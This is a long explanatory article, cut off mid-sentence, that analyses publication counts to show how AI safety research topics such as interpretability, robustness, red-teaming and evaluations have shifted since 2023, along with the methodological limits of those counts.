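# How the topics of AI safety research have shifted since 2023: the evidence from publication counts

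## What is counted, and what the field looked like before 2023

AI safety research is technical work that aims to find and prevent harmful or unintended behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers work in universities, AI companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations, and their methods range from experiments on chatbots to mathematical proofs about hypothetical agents. The literature was small until the mid-2010s. It has grown several-fold since 2023, and several groups have counted papers to find out what the new work is about.

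The term "AI safety" has no agreed boundary. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), limited the term to technical research, leaving out law and politics, and still called it a "fuzzy catch-all". The areas that matter most for the argument about what has changed are evaluations, interpretability, robustness, and conceptual and theoretical work.

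### The four areas

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, gives the example of a benchmark by Kwa and colleagues (2025). The benchmark measures how reliably a model completes software tasks that take a human professional seconds (answering a question), minutes (writing a function) or hours (implementing a complex protocol).

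Interpretability is research on how a model's outputs arise from its internal workings. As Toner and Acharya point out, anyone with access to a neural network can look inside it, but they will find rows of numbers. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) wrote the most cited early paper in the area, which introduced a way to show which patterns in a picture set off activity in the deeper layers of an image-classifying network. Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious branch that tries to identify the computations themselves. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history built on a table of 323 dated events, places the start of this branch in March 2020, with Chris Olah's "Circuits" work.

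A robust system behaves as intended even when its inputs are unfamiliar or chosen to make it fail. Research on inputs chosen to cause failure is called adversarial robustness. Its founding result came from Szegedy and colleagues (2014), who found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Their classifier confidently labelled a school bus and a white dog "ostrich". Today's counterpart is the "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce text its developer meant it to refuse. Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its failures, is hard to categorize. Casper and colleagues describe it as robustness testing and also want it built into evaluations, so someone counting papers can reasonably put the same paper under robustness or evaluations, or give red-teaming its own category.

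Conceptual and theoretical work defines problems, argues about them, or proves results about idealised systems. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), for example, asked what happens if training produces a mesa-optimizer, their name for a model that itself searches for ways to meet some objective. To align such a model, its developers have to choose the right objective for training and also make sure that the model has not acquired a different one. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count of the literature, described the concept as important for long-term research but noted that nobody had yet shown its relevance to current practice. Agent foundations, the most abstract branch of this work, studies goal-directed agents in general, using tools such as decision theory. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces it to 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit,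 turned from public outreach to formal mathematics.

Theory is the hardest of the four areas to count because it is a way of working as much as a subject. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) does not separate theoretical from empirical papers, since many topics contain both. Casper and colleagues have no heading for theory either. A proof about adversarial examples will normally be classified as robustness, so a count of "theory" tends to include only the papers that fit nowhere else.

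### From papers to percentages

Counting topics means choosing a corpus (the set of documents to count), deciding which of those documents are about safety, sorting the safety papers into topics, and dividing each topic's count by some total to get its share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, for example, used the 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. Its classifier (a program that assigns papers to categories) was a language model, which used titles and abstracts to mark 2,328 papers as safety and assign each of these one of 17 topics. Other counts have used search phrases, citation links or human reading instead.

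The share of papers counted as safety research can depend heavily on how safety is defined. The classifier used in the conference count put it at 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022, while *Brainrot* (2026) used a keyword search and put it at about 9% for the same year. The keyword search included work on discrimination and hate speech, whereas the conference count has a separate class for ethics and fairness. This difference in definition probably accounts for most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the corpora also differed (*Brainrot*'s figure of about 600 safety papers at 9% implies a total near 6,700, against 4,998 in the conference count).

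Two measures describe how well a classifier or a search performs. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers, of which 100 are about safety. A classifier marks 80 papers as safety papers and is right about 60 of them.

- Precision is the fraction of marked papers that belong: 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the fraction of the papers that belong which the classifier marks: 60 out of 100, or 60%.

The count is 80 when the true number is 100, and 20 of those 80 papers do not belong in it. Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of the marked papers. Estimating recall requires searching the 920 unmarked papers for the 40 that the classifier missed, and the early counts of AI safety papers did not include this step.

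Counting errors distort a trend mainly when they change over time, and such a change can create an apparent trend by itself. If more safety researchers adopt the wording of a search phrase, so that recall rises from 60% to 80%, the number of correct hits goes up by a third even if the number of safety papers stays the same.

The choice of total matters as well, because a topic can grow and lose share in the same year. The figures in this table are invented:

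| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the corpus | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety papers | 100 | 500 |
| Interpretability papers | 40 | 125 |
| Interpretability as a share of safety papers | 40% | 25% |
| Interpretability as a share of all papers | 0.8% | 1.25% |

The number of interpretability papers has more than tripled here. Their share of safety papers has fallen by 15 percentage points because papers on other safety topics rose from 60 to 375, but their share of all papers has risen. Reporting only that "interpretability's share fell" is accurate but misleading, since most readers will take it to mean that fewer people work on the subject.

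### Two early counts

Juric and colleagues wanted to measure a field that had many surveys but few statistics. In January 2020 they searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar) for papers from 1985 to 2019, using a separate search phrase for nearly every topic. They adjusted the phrases on Scopus until samples of the results reached 90% precision, which they called "purity". The method failed for some subjects, such as verifiability, which they dropped because its results were never clean enough.

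They found that research activity had risen markedly since 2015 and that interpretability and explainable AI together were the largest source of growth. Adversarial robustness and AI ethics also grew strongly, as did value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people value), though from a much smaller base. Fairness and privacy grew slightly. There had been hardly any research on AI policy before 2018.

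The 2020 finding about interpretability includes much work that later counts leave out. One search phrase required only "explainable" next to a general term such as "machine learning". The journal with the most technical papers in the corpus was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and the most common keywords included decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929), neither of which has much to do with analyzing the inner workings of large neural networks. Much of the growth was probably in explainable AI, meaning methods that give users reasons for a prediction in medicine, transport and other applied fields. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classifies explainable AI as outside safety. Because the two counts cover different bodies of work, comparing them can't show that interpretability has since declined.

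The search was poorly suited to finding theoretical work. For corrigibility, the study of agents that accept correction from their operators, the search phrase required "AI", "risk" and one of two technical terms together. Juric and colleagues saw little attention to such long-term topics and suggested that decisions not to publish might be part of the reason. MIRI had chosen to keep most of its work private on security grounds, and other ideas appeared only in blog posts and comments. Juric and colleagues listed this bias among their study's limitations, along with over- and under-counting by the search phrases and the growing number of places to publish.

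Toner and Acharya went about it differently, by way of citations. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters according to who cites whom, so a paper can land in a safety cluster even if its authors never use a safety term. The selection ran as follows:

1. They drew up keywords for three areas, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common all over machine learning.
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. There were 42.
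3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about a safety topic.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers looked relevant.

Eight clusters survived, with 15,197 papers between them. The three areas were robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its objective should be instead of receiving it ready-made. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the technique that trains chatbots towards outputs people prefer, belongs to this family.) Because the study gives an estimate of relevance for every cluster, one can also work out roughly how many of the papers were on topic:

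| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share of the 15,197 | Papers on topic (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% | 2,500–2,900 |

The estimate for reward learning is a range because the study gives conflicting relevance figures for two of the clusters. Toner and Acharya were also unsure that reward learning belonged under safety, since much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. Robustness was the most cohesive area, and adversarial examples dominated it. The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about them. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that problem had drawn researchers away from related ones.

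All three areas grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing rapidly around 2017, while reward learning started with more papers and grew less steeply. The eight clusters were tiny compared with the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters, so Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. They expected that they had missed many relevant papers in clusters mainly about other topics, but did not estimate how many.

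The total excluded conceptual work. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on the risks and future of AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and judged about 41% of it relevant to safety. But fewer than half of the cluster's papers counted as AI papers, so it failed the test in step 2 and they put it in an appendix.

The two studies give different impressions of the field, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because one found that interpretability drove its growth and the other that robustness was its largest part. Their searches also differed in breadth. Juric and colleagues searched for robustness using only the phrase "adversarial examples", and used one phrase each for interpretability and explainability.

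Later counts that reach back before 2023 disagree about the field's early makeup. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts interpretability at 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and agent foundations at 17.6%, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists adversarial robustness as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. These percentages are based on very few papers. The conference count found only 26 safety papers in 2020, and the shares in *Whose Safety?* could come from as few as 19 and 6 papers out of 34, so any claim that theory once made up a sixth of the field may rest on six papers. Evaluations have no early baseline because neither Juric and colleagues nor Toner and Acharya had a category for them.

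### Why 2023 is the dividing year

*A genealogy of AI safety* recounts how ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made AI a mainstream political issue, and how Britain and the United States set up safety institutes in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The increase in papers came later. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 101 safety papers in 2023, or 1.5% of those accepted, and 370 in 2024, or 4.2%. In conference data, at least, 2023 is therefore better treated as the last year before the jump.

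## Counts across all published research

The increase comes a year earlier in the widest count of AI safety research than in conference papers, which are a small part of the literature. This count is part of the Research Almanac, a public dashboard from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers data through the end of 2023, reports an especially big jump in AI safety research that year.

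The Almanac draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a private collection of records for more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO and CSET assemble it from five sources, including the preprint server arXiv and two large catalogues, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. They merge duplicate records and, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, date each article by the earliest year any source gives. A paper that went online in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024 therefore counts towards 2023 here and towards 2024 in a conference count. This may partly explain why the increase appears earlier here.

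### How ETO identifies a safety article

With nearly two million English-language AI articles to sort, ETO trained a classifier to imitate the judgement of staff who had read a few thousand. The work went as follows:

1. ETO wrote a definition of AI safety research with the help of CSET's subject experts. Staff tried it out on articles, and ETO revised it several times.
2. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be relevant, some from the corpus and others from safety-related conferences, workshops and online repositories. They marked each one as safety research or not.
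3. ETO wrote labelling functions, which are simple rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. A rule might vote yes, for instance, whenever "adversarial example" appears in an abstract. Of the 83 rules, 69 looked for words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue and year, and 14 went by whether its wording resembled that of a particular group of articles. ETO kept a rule only if it had at least 74% precision on a development set.
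4. ETO applied the rules to a larger set, drawn partly from 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read for the purpose, and combined the votes into one label per article. Such labels are "weak": rules make more mistakes than readers do, but they can label thousands of articles at almost no cost.
5. ETO trained the classifier on the weak labels and tested it on articles that it had held back.
6. ETO ran the classifier over every article in the corpus that had an English title or abstract and that separate classifiers had marked as AI research.

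In the test, ETO measured 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall, which works out at about 109 marked articles for every 100 true ones.

These rates don't apply to the whole corpus, because safety research made up a much larger share of the test articles. ETO gives an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% across safety and non-safety articles. The four figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with nearer 2% of AI research as a whole. They also imply that the classifier wrongly marked about 13% of the non-safety articles in the test. At that rate it would have wrongly marked over 150,000 of the 1.2 million AI articles from 2017–2022, but it marked only about 30,000 in total. It must make far fewer such mistakes on ordinary AI papers, most of which are clearly not about safety, but the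 documentation gives no precision for the full corpus.

Other CSET researchers independently judged 256 of the articles and agreed with the original readers on 75%. Two people who each selected 30% of articles at random would agree on 58%, so the definition helps, but readers still rely a good deal on their own judgement.

Two features of the classifier could distort the trend. Some of its labelling rules used the year of publication, which may have made growth look larger than it was if they favoured recent articles. The classifier also appears to date from 2023, and ETO's log of major changes records no retraining since, so it may miss papers that use terms that became common later. That would make growth look smaller than it was. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

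### What the definition covers

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under the conditions in which people use them. The central concern is that a system can perform well in the laboratory but badly outside it. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

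ETO's broad definition of AI safety research covers robustness, alignment with human values, explainability, unwanted bias, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and even user training if it affects how safely a system works. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves out much of this, so the two counts cover quite different research. ETO acknowledges that readers who care mostly about longer-term risks may have another body of research in mind.

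ETO's rules also normally exclude research agendas, studies of the research field itself, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and theoretical or normative arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. In ETO's example, a paper arguing that utilitarianism is a better moral theory than its rivals, and that AI developers should therefore adopt it, would probably not count, but a paper describing a method for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would.

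Other papers are only less likely to count. These include papers on public policy, papers that argue from better benchmark scores, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for future research. The rule was to leave out any article whose argument or relevance to AI was unclear.

ETO's rules therefore undercount conceptual work by design. The paper on mesa-optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues mainly defines a problem, so a reader following the rules might well have rejected it. The Singapore Consensus would be excluded because it is a research agenda. ETO also restricts "side effects" to the direct results of a system's actions, which rules out papers on topics such as how AI might eventually destabilise governments. Proofs about robustness would still count, because ETO judges papers by how directly they bear on the safety of real systems, whether or not they contain experiments.

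ETO's total may not show whether theoretical work has declined. If the classifier misses most conceptual papers every year, their number could double or halve with little effect on the total. The corpus is also not designed to collect blog posts, where some of this work appears.

The definition is less clear about evaluations. It covers testing "in deployment environments", which fits a hospital trial of a medical system better than a laboratory test of whether a chatbot could help with a cyberattack. The laboratory test is more about how people could misuse a model than whether it performs its intended function, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

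### Three editions

ETO has published the count in three editions, each covering six years.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of all AI articles | With a US author | With an author in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | about 3% (implied) | 21% | 12% |

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that output grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, to just over four times its 2017 level. For 2018 to 2023, ETO reported growth of 312%.

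The estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research is a six-year average, and the share rose during those years. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022. Safety research grew faster, nearly doubling its share. If both had grown at a steady rate, the share would have gone from a little under 2% to about 3%. Safety was still a small subject at the end of the period compared with computer vision, which accounted for 32% of AI articles over the same years, robotics (15%) and natural language processing (11%). Toner and Acharya's estimate of less than 1% came from a much narrower selection. At the main machine-learning conferences, the share has risen from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

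The total for 2019–2024 can be estimated from ETO's country figures. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with a US author, or 21% of the total, which implies between 55,000 and 58,000 safety articles, allowing for rounding. The same calculation for all AI research (261,681 US articles at 14%, and 459,932 Chinese articles at 25%) gives about 1.85 million articles. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research. The rise from 2% is smaller than it looks, because the 2017–2022 figures (30,000 out of 1.2 million) already give a share of about 2.5%.

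From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a very low base. If each country had grown at a steady rate, India would have gone from about 65 articles a year to about 1,000, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500. Those increases would have been roughly equal, and China's would have been larger, at about 1,700. Over the six years, safety made up 4.5% of AI articles in the United States, 1.5% in China and 1.2% in India.

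### Why subtracting one edition from the next fails

The earlier edition's count of 30,000 safety articles covers 2017 to 2022, and the later edition's count of 45,000 covers 2018 to 2023. The difference of 15,000 is therefore the output of 2023 minus the output of 2017. If growth was steady, researchers published about 2,200 articles in 2017, which puts 2023 at about 17,000.

The same calculation gives an implausible result for 2024. The difference between 56,000 and 45,000 is the output of 2024 minus that of 2018. Since 2018 had about 3,000 articles, 2024 would have had about 14,000. That would mean safety research shrank by a sixth in a year when safety papers at the main conferences more than tripled.

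The US figures show that ETO's data changed between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had a US author. The later edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. Since US output was growing, the total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. Some articles must have dropped out of the safety count or lost their link to the United States, or both.

ETO's records suggest several causes. In October 2025 ETO revised the underlying sources and the software that matches authors to institutions, and its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) describes the newer author data as more accurate. An earlier report, CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, lists six databases behind the corpus, including Web of Science, which is not among the five used today. Dropping a database can remove articles from every year.

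ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete and that it keeps adding records for all earlier years. Some of the 15,000 articles that seem to belong to 2023 may therefore be older papers that ETO added after publishing the 2017–2022 edition.

For the same reasons, the fall in the US share from 40% to 21% is weak evidence that American researchers produced a smaller proportion of the research. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that an article with no recorded affiliation counts towards the world total but not towards any country. A change in how many affiliations ETO can identify will therefore change every country's share, even if everyone publishes as much as before.

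A reliable yearly series needs one classifier and one fixed copy of the data. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a public file that applies the same AI safety classifier to the works in OpenAlex, so outsiders could build such a series. They would also need to mark years whose data are still incomplete, as ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* does for its yearly counts of AI articles.

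### What the data show about topics

The Almanac does not divide safety into subtopics such as interpretability and evaluations. ETO's other tool, the Map of Science, which Toner and Acharya used for their early count, gives some idea of these subtopics. It now sorts articles into nearly 92,000 clusters by citation links and text similarity. In its analysis for 2017–2022, ETO picked out prominent, fast-growing clusters on data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

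However, the map is poorly suited to tracking change. ETO's *Documentation* describes it as a snapshot that cannot show how the concepts in a research area have evolved. CSET rebuilt the map after Toner and Acharya did their analysis but before they published it. Their eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so they could offer readers only the closest match to each. The map's current safety filter is also looser than the one Toner and Acharya used. It selects any cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety, while they required about 40%.

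Some topics are easier to find on such a map than others. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched the corpus for terms connected with trustworthy AI, such as "robustness" and "explainability". CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, which summarizes their results, reports that "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" were spread widely across AI research, while interpretability, explainability and privacy were concentrated in fewer clusters. A search for safety clusters will therefore tend to find explainability research and miss robustness research that is scattered among papers on other subjects.

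Toney and Probasco identified 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched their terms. ETO's *Who cares about trust* counts 29,858 articles in these clusters over five years, almost exactly the Almanac's total at the time. The totals match largely by coincidence, because privacy was one of the most prevalent topics in the clusters and the Almanac leaves out most privacy research.

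The best evidence of a shift between topics comes from *Adversarial machine learning*, a page that ETO added to the Almanac in 2026. It covers 2019–2024, and its country figures imply about 33,000 articles in total. The table compares growth in adversarial machine learning with growth in AI safety and in AI as a whole, for the seven countries that have all three figures.

| Country | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning | All AI |
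|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,481% | 395% | 212% |
| China | 365% | 105% | 119% |
| Germany | 139% | −13% | 43% |
| Canada | 137% | 42% | 43% |
| Japan | 130% | 12% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 23% | 48% |
| United States | 66% | −9% | 35% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all seven countries, while adversarial machine learning grew more slowly than AI research in every country except India. In the United States and Germany, the number of adversarial articles fell, not just their share. Gaps in the data for 2024 would lower all three columns, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between safety and adversarial research. If the adversarial papers within ETO's safety count followed the same course, most of the growth in safety research came from other topics, such as explainability, bias or alignment, though the Almanac does not show which.

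The counts on the two pages partly conflict, though. China has 8,984 articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on safety, even though ETO's definition of safety includes adversarial inputs. At least 2,200 Chinese articles must therefore be counted as adversarial but not as safety research. The safety classifier may have missed some of them. Others may concern generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other and have little to do with attacks.

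A change of vocabulary could also explain some of the decline. Someone who would have studied altered images in 2019 might now study jailbreaks. If ETO's software does not classify that work as adversarial machine learning, the topic will appear to shrink even though the same researchers are still working on much the same problem.

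## Counts of papers accepted at the main conferences

Conference proceedings contain far fewer papers than ETO's corpus, but they show shifts between topics more clearly. Each conference publishes a complete list of its accepted papers, so the totals for past years stay fixed and a researcher can apply one classifier to every paper.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* presents the results of a project called the AI Safety Research Tracker. Its three conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The language model behind the count, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first sorted all 55,794 papers into four classes:

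- AI safety, which here means research on the most advanced models and on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model assigned each safety paper one of the 17 topics, or subdomains, and scored how central safety was to the paper. A separate pass searched the full texts for the safety organisations and funders behind the papers.

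| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row understates the latest increase, because NeurIPS 2026 had not taken place when the project made its count. *Whose Safety?* lists 7,033 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2025. The Tracker found similar safety shares at all three conferences, so about 430 of those papers were probably about safety. The same two conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, more than twice that estimate.

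### Larger conferences and a larger share

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose 7.4-fold, from 101 to 744. It rose because the conferences accepted 1.85 times as many papers overall and the share about safety grew almost fourfold, from 1.5% to 6.1%. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, the conferences would have accepted about 187 safety papers in 2025. The other 557 came from the increase in share.

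Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the conferences grew mainly because they received more submissions. However, the Tracker has no data on rejected papers. If reviewers became more favourable to safety research after 2023, its share of accepted papers would have risen faster than its share of submissions.

Part of the increase comes from machine learning's shift to large language models, which are the subject of much current safety research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked the keywords of 80,814 papers at the Tracker's three conferences plus ACL (language processing) and CVPR (computer vision). They found 944 papers with a keyword containing "language model" in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, a fourfold rise. Safety papers in the Tracker grew nearly twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the two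 sets of papers differ, but it suggests that safety research became a larger share of research on language models.

### A second count, of ten conferences

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 for *Whose Safety?*, a study of whether safety research deals with racial harm. They found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. *Whose Safety?* also breaks down safety research by topic.

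Their corpus takes in the Tracker's three conferences, a general AI conference (AAAI), three conferences on language processing and three on AI ethics. The ethics conferences make little difference to the safety figures, since 97% of the safety papers appeared at the other seven. The classification had three steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainable AI, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to keep a paper as safety or ethics if in doubt, and it kept 3,172 as safety papers.
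2. A later version of the same model read these papers again, with a much longer prompt, and judged whether safety was a side note, one of two equal aims, or the main aim. Silva and Oduro dropped the side notes, which left 2,182 papers.
3. The second model also gave each paper one of 19 subdomains, which belong to seven broader groups.

By this count there were 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose eightfold, while the total number of accepted papers grew 1.9-fold, so safety's share grew 4.3-fold. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213.

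These figures are very close to the Tracker's, but the two counts are far from independent. Of the papers Silva and Oduro counted, 59% came from the three conferences the Tracker covers. Both projects gave titles and abstracts to DeepSeek models and used nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the Tracker's subdomains appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. A mistake in the shared method would probably affect both counts.

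### How reliable the labels are

The Tracker's researchers revised their instructions to the model until the results matched their criteria, and they published its reasoning for every paper so that anyone can look for mistakes. However, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports no precision or recall, and it acknowledges that the line between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

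Silva and Oduro did more to test their labels. They had a second language model, Gemma 4, relabel samples of several hundred papers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Is the concern more than a side note? | 85% | 0.46 |
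| Which group of subdomains? | 85% | 0.83 |

One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On whether to keep a paper in the first step, she agreed with the original model in 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper it should have dropped. On the side-note question, she agreed with it in 29 of 34 cases. She did not check the subdomains, so the topic figures rely on agreement between two language models, which may make some of the same mistakes.

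Whether side notes are counted has a large effect on how fast the field appears to grow. Before Silva and Oduro removed them, safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. They reasonably take this roughly constant gap as a sign that the growth is real, but it changes the growth rate a great deal because the starting share is tiny. Adding 1.5 points to each year gives about 2.0% in 2020 and 7.9% in 2025, a fourfold rise, compared with a thirteenfold rise in the final count. From 2023 to 2025, the share would have risen 2.6-fold instead of 4.3-fold. The two models also agreed least on the side-note question, so the direction of the trend is much more certain than its size.

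### What the papers are about

The table shows both projects' topic totals. Alignment training covers methods such as RLHF, and scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
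| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 (0.6%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
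| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| All others | 27 (1.2%) | 13 (0.6%) |

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both counts, but that depends partly on how the others are divided. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25.1% of the Tracker's safety papers and 25.2% of Silva and Oduro's, though the split between the two topics differs widely. If safeguards are also included, as research on defending models from attack, the combined topic is larger than interpretability in the Tracker but still smaller in *Whose Safety?*.

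Evaluations look like a very small topic, especially evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The Tracker has no category for more general safety tests, so its model must have put any such papers under red-teaming or another heading. *Whose Safety?* has two more evaluation categories, but the three together contain only 115 papers, or 5.3%.

The choice of corpus makes the topic look smaller than it is. Silva and Oduro left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are an obvious place to publish a new test. The Tracker appears to have done the same, since its totals for the three conferences that both counts cover match theirs in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and differ by one paper in 2024. Many evaluations also appear as company or institute reports that nobody submits to a conference.

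The same applies to some newer topics. The Tracker found only 9 papers on control (research on preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and 5 on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw in order to study it). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* warns that a large part of safety work consists of workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The count is therefore best read as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

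The Tracker's totals cannot show a trend by themselves, because 2,113 of its 2,328 safety papers (91%) date from 2024 to 2026. The project reports that adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. It also found almost no early papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, deception or monitoring. But the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in 2020–2022 and 101 in 2023, so which topic came first could depend on a few dozen papers.

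### How the mix changed

*Whose Safety?* gives topic shares for 2020 and 2025. Interpretability and understanding, a group that also includes monitoring, fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Three other groups rose together from 18% to 60%:

- robustness and defence, made up of red-teaming and adversarial robustness
- capability control, which in practice consists entirely of alignment training
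- threat modelling and evaluations, which includes safeguards

Silva and Oduro describe this as a shift from understanding models to attacking or constraining them.

The main conferences accepted only 34 safety papers in 2020, including 19 on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations. In 2025, they accepted 417 on interpretability and 8 on agent foundations. These topic counts are calculated from each year's shares. Subtracting both years from the six-year totals gives the counts for 2021 to 2024 as a third point of comparison. The figures marked "about" could be off by a few papers because of rounding.

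| Group | 2020 (34 papers) | 2021–2024 (866 papers) | 2025 (1,282 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 343 (39.6%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Robustness, capability control, threat modelling | 6 (18%) | about 431 (50%) | about 769 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 23 (2.7%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Oversight and governance | 3 (9%) | about 69 (8%) | about 88 (7%) |

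The main conferences accepted 6 papers on agent foundations in 2020, an average of just under 6 a year from 2021 to 2024, and 8 in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the subject "almost disappeared", but only its share of safety papers fell, as the rest of the field grew. The number of interpretability papers rose about 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share still fell because the three groups concerned with attacks, training and safeguards grew faster, from 6 papers in total to about 769.

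How much weight can 34 papers bear? One way to answer is with a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion based on a small number of cases. If a topic has a share p of n papers, the 95% interval is

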